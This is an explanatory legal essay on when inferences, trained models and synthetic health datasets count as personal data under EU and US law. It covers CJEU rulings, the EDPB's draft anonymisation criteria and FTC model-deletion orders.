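Information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to her, a test the EDPB explains in its 2026 draft guidelines on anonymisation. Content is the simplest link, as when a patient's chart describes the patient. Purpose covers information about something else that an organisation uses, or is likely to use, to evaluate or influence someone. A house's value relates to its owner when an official uses it to work out her taxes. A car's service record can relate to the mechanic if the garage uses it to judge his productivity.

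Data can also relate to a person through its effect, without any such intention. A taxi firm might collect its cars' locations only to plan better routes, but the same data shows when a driver takes a break and how well he is working, so it also relates to him. The EDPB adds that there must be a "concrete possibility" of someone treating the person differently as a result, so the test does not cover every remote consequence.

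Information about a group can also relate to one of its members. In another of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes the total salary of its engineers, €550,000 a year. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that the five in one team together earn €480,000. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

An inference about someone doesn't automatically make its source her personal data, though. The EDPB describes a bank whose anonymised loan records show that people with certain attributes often fail to repay. If the bank concludes from this pattern that a new applicant is a high risk, that conclusion is her personal data, but the old records aren't, because she was never in them. For someone who was in the original data, the EDPB suggests a leave-one-out comparison. If the inference works just as well without her records, it comes from knowledge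 about people in general.

The woman could therefore have rights over her own 60% score but not over the hospital statistic it is based on, even though her chart helped produce that statistic.

### An asylum file and an exam script

Three applicants for residence permits in the Netherlands asked to see the internal notes, or "minutes", on their cases, each of which contained the applicant's details and an official's legal analysis. In a ruling usually called *YS* (CJEU (2014)), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that details such as name, ethnicity and religion were personal data but that the analysis was not. The Court reasoned that the analysis was, at most, information about how officials had applied the law to the applicant's situation.

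The court reasoned that people are given access to their data so that they can check it and have mistakes corrected, and that an applicant couldn't check a legal analysis in that way. Letting applicants read the analysis would give them a right to government documents, which data protection law doesn't provide. The Dutch authorities could withhold the minute itself, as long as they gave each applicant a full and intelligible summary of the personal data in it.

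Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, did better. After failing an exam, he asked the accountancy institute for his personal data. It withheld his exam script, and Ireland's data protection commissioner agreed that the script wasn't personal data. In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the CJEU held that his answers were personal data because they showed what he knew and how he reasoned, the institute had collected them to evaluate him, and the result could affect his career. The examiner's comments were Nowak's personal data for the same reasons, and they were the examiner's too. Similarly, a note about family history in the chart of the woman's sister could be personal data about both of them.

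Nowak's right to correct inaccurate data didn't let him change his wrong answers, because the exam was meant to record what he knew at the time. He could ask for a correction if the institute had mixed up two candidates' scripts, or if the comments didn't accurately record what the examiner thought. The exam questions weren't his personal data.

The two rulings are hard to reconcile, since an examiner's comments and an official's analysis are both assessments of someone's case. The most plausible difference is that the examiner was judging Nowak himself, while the official was working out what the law required. On that reading, a prediction about the woman's heart is her personal data, but the general formula that produced it is more like the exam questions.

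The CJEU also contrasted an exam with a representative survey, which collects information that doesn't depend on the particular people who answer. Training a generator on 10,000 charts resembles the survey because the hospital wants to learn about patients in general, while running the finished tool on one patient resembles the exam.

### Sensitive facts that someone could infer

The GDPR gives extra protection to sensitive data, including data about health and sexual orientation. An organisation can use this data only if it meets an additional condition, such as explicit consent. A Lithuanian case raised the question of whether ordinary data counts as sensitive if someone can infer a sensitive fact from it.

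Lithuania required people who received public funds to declare their interests, including those of a "spouse, cohabitee or partner", and published the declarations online, according to Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*. A partner's name isn't sensitive in itself, but readers can often deduce someone's sexual orientation from it. In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), often called *OT*, the CJEU therefore held that publishing the name counted as processing sensitive data. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis writes in *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* that, as a result, people could oppose the online publication of ordinary details that reveal something sensitive, unless this is strictly necessary.

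The inference doesn't have to be certain. In the 2024 *Lindenapotheke* case, the court treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even though a customer might be buying them for somebody else.

This approach protects people before anyone has drawn the inference, but it is hard to limit. A surname can suggest a religion, and a shopping list can suggest a pregnancy. If every such hint counted, most customer databases would contain sensitive data, and the amount would grow as prediction improved. The court hasn't said how probable an inference must be, so a company can't easily tell which of its records need the extra protection.

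### Explaining a credit score

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a woman was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a credit agency had actually applied to her data. The agency couldn't just send her a formula or a description of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result. She could also ask for the credit profile itself, since the GDPR covers personal data that a company generates as well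 as data it collects.

Austrian law had generally denied people access when it would expose a trade secret, and the court ruled out any such blanket denial. A company that wants to protect a secret has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

This right to an explanation applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. If the woman's doctor considers the tool's output and then makes up his own mind, she can still ask for her score, but she may not be entitled to an explanation of it. But organisations can't avoid the rule just by passing a score to someone else. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit agency makes the automated decision itself when lenders rely heavily on its score.

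### Which rights reach an inference

Regulators often sort personal data into three types. People provide some of it, for example by filling in a form. Organisations observe some of it, such as readings from a patient's wearable heart monitor. They infer the rest, often by combining the other two.

The right of access covers all three types, but the right to portability, which lets people take their data in a machine-readable format and give it to a competitor, covers only data that the person "provided". The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on the right to data portability* (2016) interpret this to include observed data, such as a listener's history on a music service, but not inferences, such as a customer profile that an energy company builds from smart meter readings. Věra Jourová, then the EU's justice commissioner, told the Working Party that including observed data might go beyond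 what legislators had agreed. The EDPB, which replaced the Working Party, later endorsed the guidelines.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes a similar distinction. It gives people access to the data their connected devices generate, whether or not that data is personal. An explanatory recital excludes information that a company has inferred or derived through additional investment, particularly with complex proprietary algorithms, unless the company and the user agree otherwise. The owner of a heart monitor can therefore demand the readings under the Act, but not the manufacturer's prediction of when she will have a heart attack. She can still use the GDPR to see the prediction because it is about her.

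| Right | Provided, such as symptoms she reports | Observed, such as heart monitor readings | Inferred, such as her 60% risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access (GDPR) | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not to a legal analysis like the one in *YS* |
| Correction (GDPR) | Yes | Yes | Yes, but a prediction isn't inaccurate just because it doesn't come true |
| Erasure (GDPR) | Yes, on certain grounds | Yes, on certain grounds | Yes, on certain grounds |
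| Portability (GDPR) | Yes, if the organisation relies on consent or a contract | Yes on the same condition, according to regulators | No |
| Access under the Data Act | Only if a connected device records it | Yes, for connected devices | No, unless the parties agree |

A reasonable argument for this difference between access and portability is that a competitor receiving the inferences would benefit from the first company's analysis without doing the work, whereas a person can check an inference without transferring it to another company. The argument is weaker in medicine, because a diagnosis is an inference, and a patient who changes doctors needs it as much as her raw results. The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation adopted in 2025, will make it easier for patients to take such records with them, although the first of those rights won't apply until 2029.

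It is harder for people to correct a prediction about themselves than to see it. The Working Party's 2018 guidelines on profiling give the example of a surgery whose computer places a patient in the group most likely to get heart disease. The classification can be statistically correct even if he never develops the disease. The Working Party suggested that he could add a statement to his record, perhaps based on a more thorough assessment elsewhere. The statement would record his view, but the original classification can stay on file.

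### Three American laws

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but some state laws cover derived information explicitly.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 protects fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the face, hand or eye. It also protects information based on them, "regardless of how it is captured, converted, stored, or shared", if it is "used to identify an individual". In *Rivera v. Google* (2017), a federal judge explained that without this second protection, a company could try to escape the law by converting a face scan into a string of numbers. People can sue under the Act without waiting for a regulator, which has made it unusually powerful. But it excludes information captured from patients in a health care setting, so it wouldn't help the woman with her hospital scans.

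Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 defines health data to include information "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information" when a company uses it to link a consumer to a health condition. The definition specifically covers inferences from machine learning. The state attorney general's guidance gives the example of a retailer that assigns shoppers a pregnancy score based on what they buy. The score is health data even if the purchases are ordinary shopping data, so the retailer would generally need consent to use it for anything beyond what the shopper asked for.

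California's consumer privacy law treats inferences as personal information if a business draws them to create a profile of a consumer. The California Attorney General's *Opinion No. 20-303* (2022) concludes that a consumer's right to know what a business holds about her covers these inferences, even those based on public records that the business wouldn't have to disclose. Kevin Kiley, the state legislator who asked for the opinion, had raised the argument that a business doesn't "collect" an inference that it generates itself. The Attorney General replied that the right covers information collected about a consumer, not just from her. A full postal code that a business works out to deliver a parcel and then deletes isn't covered, because the business hasn't used it to predict anything about the consumer.

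California's right to delete covers information that a business collected from the consumer, not all information about her. Read literally, the law lets her see that a shop has labelled her as pregnant but does not let her make the shop delete the label. The law also exempts nonprofit organisations and many medical records, so it would not cover a typical hospital's charts.

All three laws protect derived information only while it points to a particular person. If they applied to the 511 people whose scans went into Microsoft's FaceSynthetics dataset, the Illinois law might cover the scanning, but probably not the 100,000 artificial faces, because nobody uses those to identify the people scanned. None of these laws gives people rights over a derivative just because their data contributed to it. It is hard to tell whether a trained model can still identify a contributor.

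### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford argued that European law treated inferences as "economy class" personal data, which people could often see but had little power to challenge. In *YS* and *Nowak*, the EU's Court of Justice had treated data protection mainly as a way to check the information that goes into an assessment, leaving complaints about the assessment itself to other laws.

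They proposed a new right covering "high-risk" inferences. These are inferences that damage someone's privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify and feed into important decisions. An organisation would have to justify such an inference before using it, by showing that:

- the data is an acceptable basis for the inference;
- the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision in question;
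- the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could then challenge inferences that they thought unreasonable.

The first requirement would add the most to existing law. The California Attorney General cites research showing that phone habits, such as letting the battery run out, can predict whether someone is creditworthy. Suppose a lender proves that this works. Under the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, a rejected borrower could find out that her battery habits had counted against her and contest the decision. Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal would also require the lender to justify using battery habits at all, however accurate the prediction was.

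Critics can object that making a company justify the conclusions it draws from lawfully held facts comes close to regulating thought, and that human underwriters often act on hunches. The legal scholar Jane Bambauer argued in *Is Data Speech?* (2014) that American free speech protections should cover the collection of data because it is part of creating knowledge. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down, on free speech grounds, a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing.

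The objection is stronger against rules about drawing conclusions than against rules about acting on them. American lenders already have to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, and employers can't reject applicants because of their race, whatever they believe. A duty to justify inferences that decide who gets a loan would extend these rules. Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal would also cover inferences that only damage someone's privacy or reputation. The objection has more force there, since a newspaper or a historian might draw the same kind of conclusion.

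Companies also worry about trade secrets. During California's rulemaking, businesses warned that disclosing inferences could reveal how they had made them, but the Attorney General received no concrete example of this happening. Wachter and Mittelstadt would require an organisation to show that its methods were reliable, as well as disclose the result. The arrangement in *Dun & Bradstreet*, where the company shows its methods to a regulator or court and not to the customer, could help. But a regulator would need statisticians to judge the company's evidence, and deciding what counts as "acceptable" would still involve moral judgment.

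The right would let the woman challenge an insurer that raised her premium because of a doubtful prediction, whether or not her chart was used to train the model.

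## Is a trained model or a synthetic dataset personal data?

The woman's rights over a prediction don't extend to the model that made it. She can ask the hospital to tell her what its generator holds about her, or to erase her details, only if the generator contains her personal data. In that case, anyone who keeps a copy of the generator may also have duties to her. Otherwise, data protection law covers the training but not the trained generator.

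### Can a list of numbers be personal data?

Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards argued in *Algorithms that Remember* (2018) that a trained model can sometimes be personal data. At the time, lawyers mostly thought of a model as its maker's intellectual property. Veale and his colleagues pointed to membership inference and model inversion, an attack that combines a model with some facts about a person to work out others. They compared a model vulnerable to these attacks with pseudonymised data. The model's weights mean nothing to most people, but someone who already knows part of a patient's record can use them to recover more of it.

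This argument is stronger for some attacks than for others. In 2014 Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues used a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, to guess patients' genetic markers from their dose and background details. But genes affect how much warfarin anyone needs, so the method can also work on patients whose records weren't in the training data, and a correct guess doesn't show that the model retains anything about the patient.

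In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority took the opposite view in a discussion paper on large language models. Training breaks text into tokens, so a surname may be split into two or three fragments, and the model stores numbers that describe how fragments relate. Unlike a phone number, a fragment doesn't identify anybody. The authority concluded that merely storing a language model doesn't count as processing personal data, and that people can't request access, correction or erasure for the model itself. They can still make those requests about a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and developers must follow the GDPR when they train on personal data.

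The point about fragments isn't convincing. An encrypted letter contains nothing recognisable either, but it is still personal data for whoever has the key. Carlini and colleagues extracted a real person's name, address and phone number from GPT-2, and these could only have come from its training data. The authority's better argument was that extracting personal data from a language model usually takes disproportionate effort. The GDPR counts only the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, so this can justify calling a particular model anonymous. But the effort has to be assessed for each model, and the argument is little help in judging a generator trained repeatedly on the same 10,000 charts.

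California's AB 1008, in force since January 2025, says that personal information under the state's consumer privacy law can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as compressed or encrypted files, metadata, and AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". The law doesn't say how likely or easy that output has to be, and a large chatbot could produce someone's correct phone number by luck. The privacy law's other limits still apply, including its exclusion of publicly available information, which may cover much of what language models learn from.

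### The EDPB's two conditions

In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that this is not always the case, and that regulators have to assess each model.

Some models can never be anonymous because their makers designed them to give out personal data from the training set. One example is a voice model tuned on a single person's recordings to mimic her. In other models, personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters. Such a model is anonymous only if both of these are so unlikely as to be insignificant:

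- someone extracts personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model;
- someone obtains it by querying the model, deliberately or by accident.

A trained model or synthetic dataset is anonymous only if the likelihood of exposing personal data is insignificant for every data subject, taking into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A generator that protects 9,999 patients but exposes one woman with a rare disease therefore isn't anonymous.

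The developer has to provide the evidence. Regulators may expect a model that anyone can download to withstand more attacks than one that only hospital staff can reach. Passing a test shows only that the model resists the attacks in that test. If the developer's documents don't show that it took effective measures, a regulator doesn't need to extract anyone's data to find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

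The EDPB wants those documents to include the ratio of training data to parameters, which affects how much of the data a model can memorize. Morris and colleagues estimate that a model can hold 3.6 bits per parameter. If the hospital's charts come to 5 million tokens and its generator has 10 million parameters, the generator could hold 36 million bits, or about 7 bits per token. The large language model in their example could hold about 0.002 bits per token. A small medical generator can therefore have thousands of times as much room for each token of a patient's chart as a large language model has for each token of its training data.

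### Copyright courts and the contents of weights

Judges in copyright cases have also had to decide whether a model contains its training data. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians. According to HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court was convinced that two versions of ChatGPT reproducibly contained the disputed song lyrics, and it held that memorising them counted as reproduction. OpenAI appealed to Munich's higher regional court in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), a Swiss law firm, and the case could reach the CJEU.

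*Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reported that the same Munich court ruled against the AI music company Suno on 31 July. The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). Those formats also discard detail, but an MP3 is still a copy of the song.

In London, Getty Images lost a similar argument in 2025 against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes the judge's finding that the model "itself does not store any of those Copyright Works". The two courts were answering different arguments, though The Freelance regards them as directly contradicting each other. The Munich court had lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced. Getty argued that a model could be an "infringing copy" even if it had kept none of the photographs, because making it had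 involved copying them. The judge allowed an appeal on what "infringing copy" means for an AI model, calling the point "both novel and important", according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

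Also in November, an adviser to the CJEU suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The opinion concerns a model's outputs, so it doesn't settle the dispute about weights.

These cases help the woman only a little. They support the idea that a model can contain a work in a form nobody can read directly. But copyright protects wording and images, so a model that had learned her diagnosis without the wording of her chart could expose her without infringing copyright. Copyright law also treats an MP3 as a copy no matter who has it, while under data protection law the same file can be personal data for one holder and not for another.

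### Personal for one holder, anonymous for another

The CJEU set out this relative approach in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which didn't have the key. Several people complained that the SRB hadn't told them about Deloitte.

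The court held that coded information is personal data only for holders who could identify people by means they are reasonably likely to use. But the SRB's duty to tell people who would receive their comments arose when it collected the comments. The SRB could identify the commenters at that point, so it should have mentioned Deloitte even if Deloitte could not identify them.

Anonymity is therefore not an intrinsic property of a dataset, as Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) puts it. The EDPB's 2026 draft guidelines on anonymisation apply this to a hospital that sends patients' records, without identifying details, to a research institute. If the institute is independent, whether it holds personal data depends on whether it can identify the patients. If it works on the hospital's behalf, the answer depends on whether the hospital can identify them, so a hospital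 can't avoid the law by hiring a contractor that can't.

Synthetic records can be personal data even if the company that buys them can't identify any patients. If the company is likely to pass them to someone who could, such as an insurer with its own claims data, the EDPB treats the records as personal data for that transfer and, indirectly, for the company too. Data can also become personal again as re-identification gets easier, and the EDPB expects AI agents to make it cheaper.

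A hospital might make the buyer promise not to identify anyone. Under the draft, such a contract can support technical protections but can't replace them, since the parties can change or ignore it. A lawyer quoted in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* (Rijo, 2026) thinks the EDPB hasn't followed its own advice. In a letter on Google's search data, the EDPB accepted anonymisation backed by contracts for click data that it called highly unique.

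### No isolation, no linkage, no inference

The EDPB proposes three criteria for deciding whether a dataset is anonymous:

- **No Record Isolation:** the data contains no unique combination of values that relates to a single individual.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can connect the data with information about the same individual held elsewhere, for example by matching sex, year of birth and postcode.
- **No Inference:** nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" inference from the data.

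Data that meets all three is anonymous. If it fails one, the holder has to investigate further and may still conclude that no one is identifiable. The consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026, and no final version had appeared by early December, so the details could change.

Isolation is an awkward test for synthetic data because almost every artificial patient with a dozen attributes will be unique, but a record that matches no real person doesn't relate to anyone. The test matters when the generator has copied a real patient's chart. The EDPB discusses AI models and synthetic data under inference because both represent correlations in the original data, and someone can query them with what they already know about a person to learn something new.

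Paragraphs 66 to 71 of the draft explain which inferences count. An inference is specific if it concerns one identified or identifiable person. A specific inference is meaningful if it is liable to affect that person's rights and interests, relies on the data under examination, and cannot be obtained from general knowledge or data about the population at large. A bank's prediction about a new applicant, drawn from a pattern in its old loan records, fails the last condition, so the records can still be anonymous.

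The best way to show whether an inference relies on someone's records is to trace how it was drawn. With an opaque model that may be impossible, so the draft allows a leave-one-out comparison. Let D be the hospital's 10,000 charts, D′ the same charts without any information about the woman, and A the whole process of training the generator and producing records. An observer wants to know S, whether she has the disease, and already has some outside information z, such as her age and home town. The comparison is between:

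Pr[S | A(D), z] and Pr[S | A(D′), z]

Suppose an observer sees synthetic records made from patients' charts, including one woman's, and becomes 30% confident that she has a particular disease. If records made without her chart would have made him only 0.01% confident, the inference depends on her chart, so the synthetic records relate to her. If he also infers that she has a 60% chance of heart disease, but would infer the same from records made without her chart, that inference doesn't show that the synthetic records relate to her.

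The draft says the two beliefs should be "significantly different" but doesn't give a threshold. Differential privacy would let the hospital cap the difference for every patient in advance, though the hospital would still have to persuade a regulator that its cap was low enough.

The observer also needs enough confidence in an inference to treat the person differently. In one of the EDPB's examples, someone infers salaries from a large organisation's data and gets only one right, with no way to tell which, so the method doesn't violate the criterion. This could help the hospital, because a buyer who sees a rare disease in a synthetic row may not know whether the generator made it up. But it wouldn't have helped the person from the Netherlands in the census data that Yao and colleagues tested. There, the value appeared only when the person's own record was included, so seeing it showed that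 the generator hadn't made it up. If the generator had invented the value in 30% of the datasets made without the record, against 92% of those made with it, an observer who started out 50% sure that the record was included could have become only 75% sure. Regulators would have to decide whether that was enough.

### From the generator to a stranger's diagnosis

Whatever the result of the test, the hospital needs a legal basis for training the generator, and it should tell patients that it is using their records to produce data that will fall outside the GDPR.

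The hospital would struggle to call the generator anonymous while it still has the charts, because it could compare any suspicious output with them and see whose it was. If the generator can produce a near-copy of the woman's chart, or supports the 30% inference about her, she has rights over what it holds about her. The hospital might reply that it can't find her in the model's weights. Article 11 of the GDPR exempts organisations from most individual requests when they can't identify the person, but she can supply extra information to help them look. For example, she could describe her disease and treatments and ask the hospital to check whether the generator reproduces them.

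Under the draft, a synthetic dataset is anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for everyone in it. The synthetic data that Yao and colleagues tested would have trouble meeting that standard. If one patient remains identifiable, the hospital has to treat the entire file as containing personal data unless it handles her part separately. The file might meet the standard if the hospital removed the risky rows, but the woman's disease would probably disappear from it.

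The company has no charts and no list of patients. If it can't find out who was treated at the hospital and won't pass the records to anyone who can, the same file may be personal data for the hospital and anonymous for the company. The woman can then make requests to the hospital but not to the company.

For the diagnostic tool, A can stand for the whole process that turns charts into a generator, then synthetic records, then the tool. If the disease is common, removing her chart would not detectably change the tool, so the tool isn't personal data about her. If her doctor ran the tool on her, she would have rights over the result. When a clinic uses it on a stranger with a cough, the result is the stranger's personal data, and the woman has no rights over it even if the tool learned to recognise the disease from her chart.

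| Step | Is it personal data about the woman? | What she can do | Where her rights stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on her chart | Yes | Be told about it; object, if the hospital relies on legitimate or public interest | The hospital may have compelling grounds to continue |
| Generator at the hospital | Yes, if it reveals something that depends on her chart | Ask for access, correction or erasure, with extra details if the hospital needs them | If the risk of identifying her is insignificant |
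| Synthetic records at the hospital | Yes, on the same condition | The same | The same |
| Synthetic records at the company | Only if the company, or someone likely to receive them, could identify her | Make the same requests to the company if so | If nobody in that chain could identify her |
| Company's diagnostic tool | Probably not | Ask for her own result if someone runs it on her | At the tool itself |
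| Prediction about a stranger | No | Nothing, because the rights belong to the stranger | At the start |

### Where the comparison gives odd answers

The comparison works best when a disease is common enough for the tool to learn it from other people. If the woman was the hospital's only patient with hers, everything the tool learned about the disease may have come from her. If so, without her chart it would not recognise the disease in anyone. By the draft's comparison, the tool could then relate to her, even if it learned only what her doctor also learned from treating her, such as that two blood results tend to go with a certain rash. The EDPB's exception for general knowledge might cover this case, but one patient is weak evidence about the population at large.

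Relatives cause a different difficulty. A careful comparison would remove the woman's chart and the line about her in her sister's. It would leave her sister's genes, from which someone could infer some of the woman's risks with or without her chart. Yet a family isn't the "population at large", which the EDPB describes as a large group no longer linked to individuals. Chatzitheodorou (2026), in *It's all 'relative'*, points out that a hospital's refusal to give relatives a genetic dataset may not prevent others from using the relatives' genetic information to identify someone in it. A comparison that removes one person at a time can miss this risk.

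Checking every patient would also take a lot of computing. Generators are partly random, so a single training run without a given patient is weak evidence, and ten runs for each of the 10,000 patients would mean training 100,000 extra generators. The hospital could start with its most unusual patients, who are the most likely to fail, but the woman cannot run the comparison herself. If a company has deleted the original data, nobody can. The draft then lets the company rely on a presumption if it can show that the inference could have come from general knowledge. That is reasonable where deletion protects people, but it may also make the company's model easier to defend once the best evidence is gone.

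### Too strict or too lenient?

*Anonymisation After SRB*, a post in the newsletter digidata, welcomes the draft's contextual approach but considers the framework too burdensome to simplify anything. A later post, *Context Is Not a Loophole*, calls much of the response from civil society groups to *EDPS v SRB* "legally poor". It argues that if lawful anonymisation becomes too unattractive, organisations will keep using personal data under messier and less transparent arrangements. Patients have a reason to take this argument seriously, because a hospital that gets no legal benefit from making a safer synthetic data generator has less reason to pay for one.

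Those who want stricter rules can point to how companies have used the label "anonymised". Italy fined the health data company IQVIA €7 million over "anonymised" data that wasn't anonymous, according to Hennis's *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (2026). In October, the law professor Douwe Korff wrote a paper on the "(ab)use" of "supposedly anonymised" data in AI training, which was published in Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026). The concern is stronger for synthetic data, because the name seems to guarantee anonymity. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) suggest that developers consider using synthetic data instead of personal data. This is sensible for records made from rules or with strong protection, but a developer could read it as permission to skip the three criteria.

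Another possible response is to change the legal definition of personal data, but White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the EU's member states agreed in October to keep the existing one in their position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. Under a wider definition that made a model personal data about everyone whose records shaped it at all, the company would have to answer requests from 10,000 people it couldn't identify, and might need to collect their names to do so.

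## What happens to a model trained on data used unlawfully?

Suppose the hospital unlawfully trained its generator on the charts after promising patients that it would use their records only for their care, and a regulator found out. An order to stop training would come too late, because the hospital would already have the generator. Some regulators have therefore issued model deletion orders, which make a company destroy a model because of how it got the training data. American lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, after the older remedy of making wrongdoers give up their profits.

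### What the FTC has made companies destroy

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued its first such order in 2019, against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The company and an app developer, Aleksandr Kogan, had run a survey that paid Facebook users a few dollars and asked for their profile data. After half of them refused to share it, the partners added a promise not to download names or other identifiable information, then collected people's Facebook IDs anyway. Commissioner Phillips wrote in *Opinion of the Commission* that they took data from at least 250,000 app users and 50 to 65 million of their Facebook friends. Kogan trained an algorithm to predict personality from the pages that survey-takers had liked, then used it to score the friends, who had not taken the survey.

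The FTC's *Final Order* gave the company ten days to destroy the data and any work product, "including any algorithms or equations", that came from it even in part. The company also had to name everyone who had received the data or anything derived from it. It was bankrupt and never answered the complaint, so nobody argued against the order. Phillips relied on the FTC's general power to stop deceptive practices and prevent similar ones, and did not separately explain why that power extends to destroying an algorithm.

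Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, it told users that it wouldn't apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, but for most of them it was already on and they couldn't turn it off. The company combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop face recognition, which it also sold to businesses. Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which became final in 2021, Everalbum had to delete its face embeddings, the strings of numbers that describe each face, unless the person consented within 90 days. It also had to destroy any model developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information, even if those users later consented.

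Read literally, that wording covers a model trained on a single user's photo among millions, even if the model retains nothing about anyone. Under the order, using the data in training is therefore enough to trigger the remedy, but only if the company broke the law to get the data.

In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a case about a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The FTC accused them of breaking a children's privacy rule by collecting children's data without parental permission. They paid $1.5 million and had to destroy models covered by the order. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) quotes the order's definition of these models, which is almost the same as the one in Everalbum's order. Rite Aid's 2023 settlement over face recognition in shops required it to delete customers' images and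 any algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same.

Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021) recounts how Rebecca Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, explained the theory after the Everalbum case. The FTC routinely makes companies give up money earned through deceptive marketing, and she thought the same principle should apply to algorithms built from unlawfully collected data. Mintz (2024) quotes her view that the authority comes from the power to order "relief reasonably tailored to the violation of the law". In these cases, no court has had to decide whether destroying a whole model is reasonably tailored when only some of its data was collected unlawfully, because every company either settled or failed to respond. The lawyers Gesser, Rubin and Gressel point out that the FTC can often use settlements to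 get remedies that a court might not order.

### One regulator left the recipient alone and another destroyed its model

The FTC now seems less willing to order deletion. In March 2026 it settled with the dating app OkCupid, which it had accused of giving a third party access to nearly three million users' photos in breach of the app's own privacy policy. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) forbids OkCupid from misrepresenting its privacy practices but doesn't require any deletion. On the same day, Commissioner Mark Meador said that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though he didn't rule them out. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, add that the FTC's $10 million children's privacy settlement with Disney didn't require deletion either.

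Clarifai, a face recognition company, received the OkCupid photos after its founder asked for them in 2014. The FTC didn't accuse it of wrongdoing. In April, Clarifai nevertheless deleted the photos and the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). It didn't say how long it had used the models, and nobody outside the company knows whether any derived models still exist elsewhere.

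South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) ordered Alipay to destroy a model it had built with data from the payment app Kakao Pay. In 2018 Kakao Pay sent Alipay its users' data three times, including their balances and how many payments they had recently made. The model estimated whether a customer would have enough money to pay in Apple's App Store. From 2019 to 2024 Kakao Pay sent data every day on about 40 million people, many of whom used Android phones and had no dealings with Apple. The PIPC (2025) fined Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won (about $4.2 million) and Apple 2.4 billion won.

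In June 2026 a Seoul court upheld the sanctions against Kakao Pay. It held that users' consent to identity checks and billing did not cover the scoring, according to Sung (2026) in *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay*. The Asia Business Daily's *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat* reported that Kakao Pay was considering an appeal. The case didn't test the order against Alipay.

The Korean approach removes more of the benefit of the breach, because Alipay had the model. It could be unfair to a company that had no way of knowing where its data came from. The California court had the same worry about researchers who received John Moore's cells. But Kakao Pay had prepared the data in the form that Alipay requested, so Alipay was hardly an innocent buyer.

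### Facebook's templates and the model it kept

In November 2021 Facebook announced that it would shut down its face recognition system and delete more than a billion people's face templates, which do the same job as Everalbum's face embeddings. It kept DeepFace, the model it had trained on users' photos to turn a photo into a template. The New York Times reported that the company hadn't ruled out using face recognition in future products. No regulator had ordered the deletion, although Facebook had recently paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under Illinois's biometric privacy law.

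Deleting the templates protected people, since the system can't identify someone without a stored template to compare with a new photo. But Facebook could make a new template from any labelled photo it still had. An order like Everalbum's would have required Facebook to destroy DeepFace too.

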